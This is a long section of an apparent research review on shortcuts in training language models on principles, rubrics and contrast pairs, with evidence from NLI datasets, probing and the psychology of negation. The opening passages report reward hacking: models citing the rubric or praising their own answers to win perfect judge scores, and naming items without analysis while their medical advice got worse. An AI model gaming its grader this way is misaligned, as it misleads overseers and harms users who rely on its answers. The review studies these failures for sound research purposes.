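Much of the recent work on judges uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular request. A judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the results. A rubric gives the judge more guidance than a general principle does, but a response can still earn credit through its wording.

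Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, found a problem much like SALMON's self-praise. They fine-tuned a model on answers that a stronger model had written with access to the rubric, then trained it with reinforcement learning on science questions. By step 600, 75.2% of its responses referred to the rubric or described their own correctness, structure or length. In one response to a physics problem, the model wrote that its answer was "at least 7000 words long" and met the rubric criteria, and the judge gave it a perfect score.

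The researchers then told the same judge to regrade the flagged responses without giving credit for such claims, and the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Another model went through the same reinforcement learning after being trained on its own responses to match the stronger model's token probabilities. It made such claims in only 1.7% of responses, and its score barely changed when regraded. Imitating answers written for a rubric may have taught the first model to talk about criteria, which the judge then rewarded. As with SALMON, an explicit ban helped once the developers knew what to prohibit.

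A response can also earn credit by mentioning the right thing without saying anything useful about it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. The table shows the average change in reward when the reward is the usual sum and when a group of criteria counts only if the response meets all of them.

| Edit | Usual sum | Grouped criteria |
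|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Recommend a needless test | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 |

A paraphrase that kept the meaning changed the reward by about one point, so only the 7.3 is clearly larger than the effect of rewording. If scores are summed as usual, a model could leave out the most important advice, name one more item and still score higher.

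After reinforcement learning on the usual sum, a 4-billion-parameter model's score for covering the rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Training with the same criteria in groups gave a score of 34.9 on the physicians' criteria, recovering about a third of the loss.

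The effect depends on what the criteria require. In science, where a criterion might require a particular derivation, 195 of 300 edits that only named an item left the reward unchanged. Criteria that require an argument are evidently harder to satisfy by just naming the item, even when the judge scores each criterion separately.

The same paper added a negative clause to each group, stating what would make the response fail, such as delaying urgent care. With these clauses and rewritten groups, recommending a needless test lowered the reward by 5.8 points. The clauses cover faults that the positive criteria leave out, so the two can complement each other. The clauses' benefit in training is less certain, because removing them lowered the physicians' score from 36.8 to 34.5, but repeated runs differed by similar amounts.

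Better judges reduce these problems but don't eliminate them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with either a weak or a strong judge and checked the results with three frontier models. They looked at criteria on which a response had earned credit since the previous check. In medicine, the share of this new credit that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

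The researchers classified about 53,000 of these mistakes. In 32.9%, the response met only part of a criterion, and in 21.1% it matched the topic without making the required claim. In another 17.9%, the judge gave credit for something the response never stated. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. Giving credit for matching the topic is an error one would expect from a judge that relies on shared words, while the others look more like careless or generous reading.

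Even with the strong judge, frontier models preferred the trained model when they had the rubric and the original model when they didn't. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to important faults that the rubrics don't mention, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it more to adding up separate criteria. Both explanations could be right, since grouping the criteria recovered only part of the loss.

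Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no judge. The model writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less likely those responses become when they remove the rubric. A small gap means the model already writes much as it would with the rubric. Within each run, this measure correlated with the frontier models' scores at 0.91 or higher, and it stopped improving partway through training with the weak judge. It is a useful warning sign, but like SAMI it relies on the probability of the whole response, so a model could narrow the gap by giving better answers or by picking up phrases the rubric encourages.

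## Shortcuts that satisfy a contrast

Training on a contrast favors any feature that reliably differs between the two sides, including features the developers didn't have in mind. This explains responses that echo a constitution, praise themselves or name an item without analyzing it.

### A rule that looks only for "not"

Suppose developers collect 1,000 pairs of a principle and its antithesis, and train a model to pick the antithesis. All the principles are affirmative, such as "mention side effects". Of the antitheses, 950 contain "not", as in "do not mention side effects", and 50 use other words, as in "leave out side effects". A rule that picks the text containing "not", and gives no answer if neither does, is right 95% of the time.

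The developers then try the rule on principles that are prohibitions, such as "do not reveal personal information", paired with the antithesis "reveal personal information when asked". The rule picks the principle every time and scores zero. Testing it on more pairs from the original collection would not have revealed the problem, because it would score about 95% on those too.

Only the 50 exceptions push the model to learn anything else, and their effect may be small. The model could memorize them, or add "leave out" as a second cue, and reach 100% accuracy without learning anything about how an assistant should behave. Changing the proportions of the data would help, but collecting 10,000 pairs in the same proportions would not. If half the principles were prohibitions with affirmative antitheses, the rule would be right less than half the time.

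### The loss in contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) has the same weakness, and its loss is simple enough that the weakness can be proved. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS to find out what a model represents as true, even when the model's answers are false. The method turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, for each. It then trains a probe, a small classifier that turns the activations into a probability that each text is true, without changing the model or using the correct answers.

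If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text, the loss for one question is:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency term on the left is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could make it zero by always outputting 0.5, so the confidence term on the right penalizes the probe unless at least one probability is close to zero.

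| Probe's verdict | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both texts false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Probably yes | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Certainly yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Certainly no | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same loss, so the loss cannot determine which of the probe's two outputs means "true". In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy. SAMI's loss has a similar symmetry.

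The loss also assumes that exactly one of the two texts is true. Most people are neither very kind nor really evil, so a probe that correctly rejected both descriptions would have the highest loss in the table. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that even CCS needs datasets with clear positive and negative cases. Many antitheses in alignment research would not meet that condition.

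Burns and colleagues anticipated one shortcut. The two texts differ in their last word as well as their truth, so a probe might respond only to "Yes" and "No". To prevent this, they subtract the average activations of the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This removes much of the effect of the final word, but only because they knew which cue to remove.

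CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly, with a correction for bias toward one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with the right answers. CCS also withstood misleading prompts. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy when asked directly, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. They argued that few features other than truth would satisfy the consistency conditions.

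### The proof that any feature will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, let h be 1 if the question mentions an animal and 0 if it does not. A probe that sets p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has zero loss, because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero. This probe answers "yes" to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?"

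A second theorem shows that any trained probe can be changed to match any other way of sorting the questions into yes and no, with exactly the same loss. Wherever the probe disagrees with the other sorting, the proof replaces both of its probabilities with 1 minus their value. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer from yes to no but leaves the consistency term at 0.01. The original confidence term would fall from 0.04 to 0.01 only because it treats high and low probabilities differently, so the proof uses a corrected version that treats them alike and stays the same after the change.

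The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. The kind of probe Burns and colleagues used can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, so it may be unable to compute many arbitrary features. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mostly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

In one experiment, researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts that asked whether a movie review was positive. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the CCS probes instead distinguished the two added words perfectly, while others, which differed only in their random starting values, did not.

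The researchers then replaced the random words with a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, the prompt explained that Alice always gives the wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answer on texts about companies, while doing well on other topics.

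The probes may have found the model's representation of Alice's beliefs, or they may only detect whether two words in the prompt match, because "positive" or "negative" appears once in Alice's opinion and again in the proposed answer. Farquhar and colleagues warn that both explanations fit their results equally well, so the experiment cannot show whether the probes detect meaning or wording.

They also compared CCS with principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction in which the activations vary most and ignores consistency. The two methods agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict, so the consistency condition probably had little effect on what CCS found. Both methods seem to find whatever feature is most prominent. With ordinary prompts that was the sentiment of the review, which is why CCS often works. A contrast can therefore teach the intended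 distinction only if nothing more prominent separates the data.

### Extra constraints

The natural response is to add constraints until only the intended feature satisfies them. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) clusters the activations as part of normalization to remove prominent but irrelevant features. That might work for "Banana" and "Shed", which form two obvious groups. *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024) derives prior probabilities from the fact that the two answers exclude each other, and reports much better accuracy on batches of yes-or-no questions.

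*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) rewrites CCS as a problem with an exact solution. The new version is about as accurate as CCS but doesn't depend on random starting values, so its result is repeatable. The result may still be wrong, because the exact solution could represent Alice's opinion.

Farquhar and colleagues expect better constraints to exclude trivial distractions but not the beliefs of simulated people. The opinions of a simulated person, Alice, are logically consistent in the same way as the truth, since she does not think a review is both positive and negative. Burns has suggested that a model would have only a few features with this consistency, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because predicting internet text requires a model to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures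 and famous people. The same difficulty arises with norms. "This reply follows the principle" and "a hurried rater would approve this reply" can both be consistent, and they agree on most replies.

Labels can directly rule out a feature that is consistent but wrong. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) trains one of its probes with labels on an easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that the probe will also work on harder questions. The equivalent for principles would be a small set of human-checked cases, chosen so that the norm and the likely shortcuts give different answers.

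### Negation as a sign of contradiction

Researchers had already found this problem in ordinary language tasks. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise sentence and a hypothesis sentence and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For the large English datasets, crowd workers read a premise and wrote a hypothesis of each kind.

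Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) showed in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the workers' writing habits revealed the labels. To contradict a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of a contradiction. On SNLI, a dataset based on photo captions, a simple classifier given only the hypotheses got 67% of the labels right, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label.

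None of these words came close to the 95% in the example above. In MultiNLI, a dataset with more varied sources, even the most common of the five strongest cues for contradiction appeared in only 7.6% of the contradictions. The shortcut consisted of many weak cues, which are harder to notice than one strong one. It also didn't explain everything the models had learned. DIIN, one of the best models at the time, was 93.4% accurate on the SNLI examples that the simple classifier got right and still 72.7% accurate on the rest.

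Deleting the cue can create a new one. If developers removed every contradiction that contains "no", the word would remain mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it would become evidence against contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing cues across the labels instead. More careful writing also seems to help. In *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, the three words most strongly associated with contradiction in the lay writers' hypotheses were all negation words, compared with only one of the top three in the experts' hypotheses.

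### Shared words as a sign of agreement

A model can also rely on how many words two texts have in common. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS for three versions of this shortcut. They trained BERT, a leading model of the time, on MultiNLI and measured its accuracy on cases where each shortcut gives the right answer and cases where it gives the wrong one. Guessing would score 50%.

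| A premise implies ... | A case where this is false | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken sequence of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| any complete clause inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

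The same model was 84% accurate on MultiNLI's own test. People found HANS fairly hard too. Those who answered some of its questions online averaged 76% accuracy, but they did about equally well whichever answer was correct.

The training data explains much of the failure. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 MultiNLI training examples that fit the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it, so the shortcut gives the right answer in 89% of them. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get these right with a second shortcut, which is to predict contradiction whenever the hypothesis drops the premise's negation. With both shortcuts, it could be right on as many as 95% of the 2,419 examples without analyzing who did what to whom.

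BERT could probably tell subjects from objects, since earlier work had found that it was good at matching verbs to their subjects. Yet it scored 0% when HANS swapped the two, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Training on MultiNLI had seldom required that ability. Similarly, a model that can interpret "need not" might ignore the phrase after training on contrasts that never require interpreting it.

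When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples built from the same sentence patterns as HANS, BERT's accuracy rose to 100% in all six groups. They then left some patterns out of the added data to test whether the model had learned a general lesson, and sometimes it had. For example, its accuracy on swapped subjects and objects rose from 0% to 100% without any added examples of that pattern.

In other cases, BERT learned a new shortcut. It originally recognized that "The authors were supported by the tourists" implies "The tourists supported the authors". After training on added data that left out this pattern, its accuracy on such sentences fell from 100% to 0%. The added data still included many passive sentences that did not imply the hypothesis, so BERT had probably learned that a passive premise never implies the hypothesis. Similarly, its accuracy at recognizing that "Because the banker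 ran ..." implies that the banker ran fell from 100% to 3%.

### Pairs with the same words

PAWS, another dataset from 2019, tests whether a model can recognize paraphrases. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but mean different things. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) point out that such pairs are rare in Quora Question Pairs, a widely used collection of 400,000 pairs. About 1,000 of its pairs use identical words, and 80% of those are paraphrases.

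The researchers made harder pairs by swapping words within a sentence, and produced paraphrases with similar words by translating sentences into German and back. Five people judged each pair. BERT, trained on the Quora pairs, was 90.5% accurate on ordinary Quora questions but only 33.5% on the harder ones. Since about 31% of the harder pairs are paraphrases, it did little better than a model that labels every pair a paraphrase. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports similar figures, 91.3% and 32.2%.

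Adding about 12,000 of the harder pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on them to 85.0%, without reducing its accuracy on ordinary questions. A model that ignores word order improved only from 29.0% to 30.0%. Better data therefore corrected many of the errors, but only in models able to represent differences in word order.

The training carried over only partly to new material. Zhang and colleagues tested DIIN on harder pairs from Wikipedia and report a score, out of 100%, that combines precision and recall. DIIN scored 46.0% after training on ordinary Quora questions, 70.5% with harder Quora pairs added, and 92.9% with harder Wikipedia pairs added.

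Developers could write contrasts of this kind for principles. "Prefer accurate answers to popular ones" and "prefer popular answers to accurate ones" contain the same words, so no single word, such as "not", distinguishes them. BERT is tiny compared with current models, and its scores are weak evidence about them. But the reason it failed still applies, because training does not reward a model for using word order when it can sort the training data without it.

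### Adding minimally edited examples

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, tried a more general remedy. They paid crowd workers to change a positive movie review into a negative one, or the reverse, without unnecessary edits. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from three stars to eight.

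The method stops incidental words from predicting the verdict. In the original reviews, "horror" predicts a negative verdict and "romantic" a positive one. The editors had no reason to change these words, so each appears equally often with both verdicts in the combined data. The table compares training sets of equal size. The Bi-LSTM is an older kind of neural network without pretraining.

| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original | Bi-LSTM, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
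|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 original | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 original, 1,700 edited | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

BERT had less room to improve, but the edits also raised its accuracy on reviews from other sources, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp.

Contrast pairs for principles have the same advantage. When the same request appears under a principle and its antithesis, nothing in the request can predict which behavior is right. But the pairing removes only the cues that both sides share. Whatever the editor changed becomes a stronger cue, and if editors tend to make the same change, the model can rely on that change alone.

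Joshi and He (2021) examined this limit in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Suppose a premise mentions two children eating pizza, and an editor turns the hypothesis "the two children are eating" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". A model trained only on such edits learns to check the verb. It may miss the contradiction when another editor changes "two" to "three", although ordinary examples might have taught it to check numbers too. If every edit inserts a negation word, the model relies on negation alone.

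A proof for a simple linear model with several genuine signals and one misleading one shows that editing every genuine signal teaches the model to ignore the misleading one. If the edits cover only some of the genuine signals, the model learns to ignore the unedited ones too. Under the proof's assumptions, partial editing is worse than no editing when the edited signals make up less than about 77% of the total squared strength of the genuine ones.

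The experimental results mostly agreed. Training on edits that only inserted words, rather than on ordinary data, raised accuracy from 74.9% to 79.3% on new edits of that kind but lowered it from 69.3% to 55.0% on edits that changed a negation. Combining more kinds of edit, without increasing the total number of examples, improved accuracy on a different dataset.

The edited data also strengthened the cue that Gururangan and colleagues had found, because editors often used negation to create contradictions. Contradictions therefore made up an even larger share of the hypotheses containing "no" or "not". Joshi and He tested models on MultiNLI hypotheses that contain a negation but do not contradict the premise. Models trained on edited data were 55.7% accurate, compared with 63.3% for models trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Developers who create antitheses mainly by inserting "not"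 are likely to have the same problem.

*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) likewise found that edited data had no advantage over an equal amount of ordinary inference data. Stronger pretraining may reduce the benefit further. In Joshi and He's comparison, edited data barely changed BERT's accuracy but lowered that of RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, from 73.8% to 70.0%. Editing seems most useful when data is scarce and the edits are varied.

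### Trading one shortcut for another

Balancing a single cue can leave another intact. The four texts below express two norms, each with and without "not".

| Text | Norm | Contains "not" | Contains "when asked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not reveal personal information | protect | yes | no |
| Keep personal information private | protect | no | no |
| Reveal personal information when asked | disclose | no | yes |
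| Do not withhold personal information when asked | disclose | yes | yes |

The word "not" no longer predicts the norm, but "when asked" still predicts it perfectly. A developer who looked only at "not" would think the set was balanced.

*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) describes a similar trade-off in models trained with the InfoNCE loss to tell individual examples apart. SAMI's loss belongs to the same family. Making the examples harder to tell apart changed which features a model learned, but often improved one feature at the expense of another. The paper proposes implicit feature modification, which encourages the model to use several features at once, and reports that it reduces shortcuts and improves generalization. For principles, this suggests checking which cues remain after each change to the contrasts, because a harder contrast is not necessarily better.

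### Edits for training reward models

Recent work on reward models combines edits that should change an answer's score with edits that should not. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) present one such method, Crome, in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. A language model first lists the qualities that make an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one of these qualities, changing as little else as possible. The reward model is trained to prefer the better version.

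Such edits can change surface features too, since a clearer answer may also be longer. To discourage the reward model from relying on length, the researchers attach the same two answers to an unrelated question and train the reward model to treat them as a tie, giving each a 50% chance of being better. If the question is about football, for example, neither a long nor a short answer about medicines is better. This method doesn't require developers to know which surface features the reward model might rely on, whereas Burns and colleagues had to know about "Yes" and "No".

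The researchers also discard new pairs that an ordinary reward model already ranks correctly and confidently. In the example with 1,000 pairs, this would focus training on the 50 that the "not" rule cannot handle.

Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a common test of reward models, by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% in safety and 7.2% in reasoning. It was also more robust than the other methods on reWordBench, a test from work on changes that preserve meaning. This is encouraging evidence that edits can make a reward model less dependent on wording, but the limit Joshi and He found still applies. If the language model leaves a quality off its list, the reward model gets no edited examples of it and may learn to discount it. Some tie labels are also questionable, because an answer with a racist insult is worse than one without, whatever the question.

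*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) includes prompts that have a language model rewrite responses the reward model has already scored. Each prompt names a quality that may explain why one response scored higher, and the language model either improves the lower-scoring response in that quality or worsens the higher-scoring one. If the scores barely change after a real improvement, the reward model was probably responding to something other than that quality.

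These methods edit responses, but a reward model that takes principles as input needs edits to the principles as well. Rewording a ban on disclosure without changing its meaning should leave the ranking of two responses unchanged. Changing "must not disclose" to "need not disclose" should remove the penalty for disclosing without adding a penalty for withholding.

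## How people process negation and learn from it

Rewording "must not disclose" as "need not disclose" teaches a model something only if the model notices the difference. People understand such words well, but they read negated sentences more slowly than affirmative ones and sometimes remember the opposite of what they read. Psychologists have also studied people who repeatedly practice rejecting an idea, which closely parallels contrastive training. Such practice seems to work best when it gives people an alternative to the idea.

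### The cost of a "not"

In a 1972 study by the psychologists Herbert Clark and William Chase, people read a sentence such as "The star is above the cross" and decided whether it matched a picture. *Verifying Negative Sentences* reviews later studies that used this task. People confirm true affirmative sentences faster than they reject false ones. With negative sentences such as "The star is not above the cross", people in some studies take longer to judge true sentences than false ones.

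Clark and Chase proposed that readers represent "the star isn't above the cross" as a core, "star above cross", with a separate "not". If the picture shows the star above the cross, the core matches it, and the reader only has to change the answer from "true" to "false". If the star is below the cross, the reader has to handle both a mismatch and the "not", which takes longer even though the sentence is true.

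However, other studies with the same sentences and pictures found that people confirmed true negated sentences faster than they rejected false ones. People would show this pattern if they first turned "not above" into "below" and then checked the affirmative sentence. That strategy works here because one symbol is always above the other, so "not above" must mean "below".

Kaup, Lüdtke and Zwaan (2006), in *Processing negated sentences with contradictory predicates*, asked whether people who read "The door was not open" end up with a closed door in mind. Kaup and colleagues favor a two-step account, in which readers first represent the open door and only later shift their attention to the closed one. *Do Not Resonate with Actions* puts the first step within about 1.5 seconds of the start of the sentence. In a related experiment, people who had read "There was no eagle in the sky" recognized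 a picture of an eagle faster if the picture matched the situation the sentence denied.

*Do Not Resonate with Actions* also reports evidence against the first step of the two-step account. The researchers used magnetic brain stimulation to measure activity in the motor system while people read about actions. They found no sign that readers were simulating the action between 500 and 700 milliseconds after a negated sentence appeared. The two-step account predicts similar motor activity for affirmative and negated sentences at that stage. *Mental simulation of the factual and the illusory in negation processing* describes the timing as still vigorously debated.

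People find test sentences like "A robin is not a tree" hard to evaluate, probably in part because they are strange things to say. Nobody thinks a robin is a tree. Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008) recorded brain activity while people read negated statements, some odd and some natural, such as a remark that red wine in moderation isn't bad for you. Readers reacted to a false word in the natural statements much as they did in affirmative sentences, but in the odd ones they reacted similarly to true and false words.

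Principles also vary in whether they negate something plausible. "Do not reveal personal information" forbids something an assistant might well do. "Summaries should not use pirate jargon" rules out something few readers would expect, so people would probably find it harder to process without an explanation.

### A core idea with a detachable "not"

Psychologists have two main accounts of what a reader stores after learning that Tom is not tidy. In the schema-plus-tag account, the reader stores the idea of a tidy person with a "not" tag. If the reader later forgets the tag, they remember Tom as tidy. In the fusion account, the reader immediately combines "not" and "tidy" and stores something like "Tom is messy".

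Mayo, Schul and Burnstein (2004), in *"I am not guilty" vs "I am innocent"*, compared the two accounts using Hebrew descriptions, with the negation as a separate word before the trait. In the first experiment, 51 students read a description such as "Tom is not a tidy person" and then judged whether a behavior fitted it. One behavior was that Tom's clothes are folded neatly in his closet, and another was that he forgets where he left his car keys.

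After affirmative descriptions, the students were faster to accept a behavior that fitted than to reject one that didn't. After negated descriptions such as "not tidy", this reversed, and they were faster to reject the folded clothes, which didn't fit, than to accept the lost keys, which did. This comparison included only correct answers, so the students had understood the description, but "not tidy" apparently still made them think of tidy behavior.

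On some trials a red background meant that the description was false. The students took longer to read a description on red than the same words on black, so the delay doesn't come only from reading an extra word. They took 1,759 milliseconds to read a description with both a "not" and a red background, about the same as the 1,750 for "not" alone. Mayo and colleagues infer that the students canceled the two markers against each other. Canceling works for "it is false that Tom is not tidy", but it would fail for "need not withhold personal information", which permits disclosure without requiring it.

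The second experiment, with 224 students, used two kinds of trait. Some, such as warm and cold, had an obvious opposite. Others, such as responsible, creative and romantic, did not, and more than 80% of people in a pretest either couldn't name an opposite or just added "not". When a negated trait had an obvious opposite, the students responded faster to behaviors that fitted the description, as the fusion account predicts. When it had none, they again responded faster to behaviors that didn't fit.

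The students then spent five minutes making words out of strings of letters before taking a surprise memory test. For each person, they saw one behavior that fit the original description and one that didn't, and had to write down that description. The table shows what they wrote for the negated descriptions.

| Kind of description | Correct, with "not" | Correct, as the opposite word | Lost the "not" | Negated the opposite word |
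|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious opposite, such as "not warm" | 70% | 13% ("cold") | 14% ("warm") | 3% ("not cold") |
| No obvious opposite, such as "not responsible" | 62% | 0% | 38% ("responsible") | 0% |

The gap between traits with and without an opposite was widest when the negation was marked by the word "not" rather than a red background. Students then dropped the "not" for 45.3% of the traits without an opposite and 9.7% of the traits with one. Forgetting alone doesn't explain these errors, because students turned "responsible" into "not responsible" only 6% of the time.

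Still, the memory test is weaker evidence for fusion than it appears. When students remembered "not warm" as an affirmative description, they wrote "cold" 85 times and "warm" 90 times. They could have produced that split by forgetting the description and picking one of the two words at random. A student who forgot "not responsible" and wrote a single word could not have guessed correctly in this way.

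The speed results avoid this problem but have a gap too. Mayo and colleagues went back to the first experiment and found seven traits that clearly belonged to one kind or the other, but the two kinds showed no significant difference. They note that seven is a small number and that the same students had seen both kinds, which might have affected how they read them.

Other work supports parts of each account. Mayo and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment in which people watched a video of an apartment and correctly denied having seen certain objects. Twenty minutes later, they were more likely to mistakenly recognize those objects than absent objects they had not been asked about. *There was not, they did not* reviews studies in which "not sharp" made people quicker to recognize a word such as "piercing", much as "sharp" did. By contrast, *The Post-verbal Effect of Negators in Mongolian Contradictory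 Negations* supports fusion for sentences such as "The window is not open", which leaves only one alternative, unlike "The skirt is not red", which leaves many.

Mayo, Schul and Rosenthal (2014) found that denying something can also make people remember it less well, so people don't always remember a denied idea while forgetting that it was negated.

### Antitheses with a word of their own

The memory errors are a reason to express an antithesis with its own word instead of "not". A reader who forgets the "not" in "summaries should not be concise" is left with the principle that the developers wanted to oppose. "Summaries should be long-winded" avoids this error because it contains no negation. Most of the antitheses that Fränken and colleagues used for SAMI already take this form.

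But replacing a negated word with its opposite usually changes the meaning. Mayo and colleagues counted "cold" as a correct memory of "not warm", but many people are neither warm nor cold. They had told half the students that a negated description meant the opposite was true, and this did not significantly affect the speed results. The other students seem to have made the same inference without being told to, much as readers turn "should not" into a ban. Replacing "not concise" with "long-winded" builds that inference into the training data.

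Exemptions are harder to rephrase, because the obvious opposite of "must mention" is "must hide", which does more than lift the duty. On the schema-plus-tag account, people are therefore especially likely to forget the negation in "need not mention side effects". "Mentioning side effects is optional" avoids the problem. It also rules out a ban on mentioning them, but a developer who lifts a requirement normally intends to allow either choice.

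### Practice in saying no

In research on prejudice, people practice responding to stereotypes repeatedly, which makes these experiments closer to model training than reading tasks are. In early studies, people who had extensive practice rejecting stereotypes about a group such as skinheads later showed less automatic activation of those stereotypes, meaning that the stereotypes came to mind unintentionally less often.

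Gawronski, Deutsch and colleagues (2008), in *When "Just Say No" is not enough*, argued that such training had combined negating stereotypes with affirming counterstereotypes, which are traits that contradict the stereotype. To separate the two, they had one group practice only negating information that fitted a stereotype and another practice only affirming information that went against it. One experiment then measured automatic stereotyping, and a second measured automatic positive or negative reactions.

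Affirming counterstereotypes reduced both stereotyping and negative reactions, while negating stereotypes increased both. The schema-plus-tag account may explain this, because a person has to think of the stereotype before rejecting it. Each round of negation could then strengthen the link between the group and the stereotyped trait, while the "no" remains separate. Practice with a counterstereotype instead strengthens the link between the group and a counterstereotypical trait.

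In *Just say no! (and mean it)*, participants rejected information with either "No" or "That's wrong", and the researchers measured their automatic racial prejudice before and after. Saying "No" made no significant difference. Saying "That's wrong" reduced prejudice when the information fitted the prejudice and increased it when the information contradicted it. This reversal is good evidence that participants were learning from what they rejected, since a general effect of practice would have moved both groups in the same direction.

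"That's wrong" is a negation because it rejects something, but it also expresses a judgment, so this training may work partly by affirming that judgment. In a second study, the changes came mainly from participants highly motivated to control their prejudiced reactions. The plain "No" also didn't backfire, unlike in the work of Gawronski and colleagues, so negation training evidently doesn't always strengthen the idea it rejects.

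Even successful training may achieve little outside the laboratory. *Reducing implicit racial preferences* (2016) tested nine ways of reducing automatic racial preferences on 6,321 people. All nine, including a sham, worked immediately, but none still worked after a delay of several hours to several days. The sham's success suggests that scores on a test given right after training can improve for reasons that have little to do with what the training taught.

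Burns, Monteith and Parker (2017), in *Training away bias*, tested whether practicing counterstereotypes reduced both automatic bias and people's use of stereotypes. The practice lowered scores on a measure of automatic bias in all three experiments. In the first two, people applied stereotypes as much as before. In the third, they applied them less, but the change in their bias scores did not explain the reduction. SAMI's bound on mutual information was a similarly poor guide to behavior.

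### Plans that name only the unwanted habit

People who want to change a habit often make an if-then plan, such as "If I am bored, then I will eat an apple." Such plans generally work well. *Planning what not to eat* (2011) tested plans that only rule out the habit, such as "If I am bored, then I will not eat chocolate." People with these negated plans thought of the unwanted response more readily, and acted on it more, than people who only intended to change or who planned a replacement. The effect was most likely when the habit was strong.

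Plans for breaking a habit seem to work when they name a replacement. *Breaking habits with implementation intentions* (2011) describes a habit and its alternative as competitors in a "horse race". Without a plan, people in the situation that triggers the habit thought of the habitual response more readily than the alternative. In three experiments, a plan that named the alternative removed the habit's advantage.

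Sometimes a plain prohibition is the only sensible choice because no replacement is available. *How Not to Fall for the White Bear* found that practice can help in these cases. Negation had less effect on people's overt behavior when they had negated instructions both often and recently. The task differed from rejecting a stereotype, so the result doesn't contradict Gawronski and colleagues. People may get better at acting on a negation without losing the association it negates.

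### What carries over to language models

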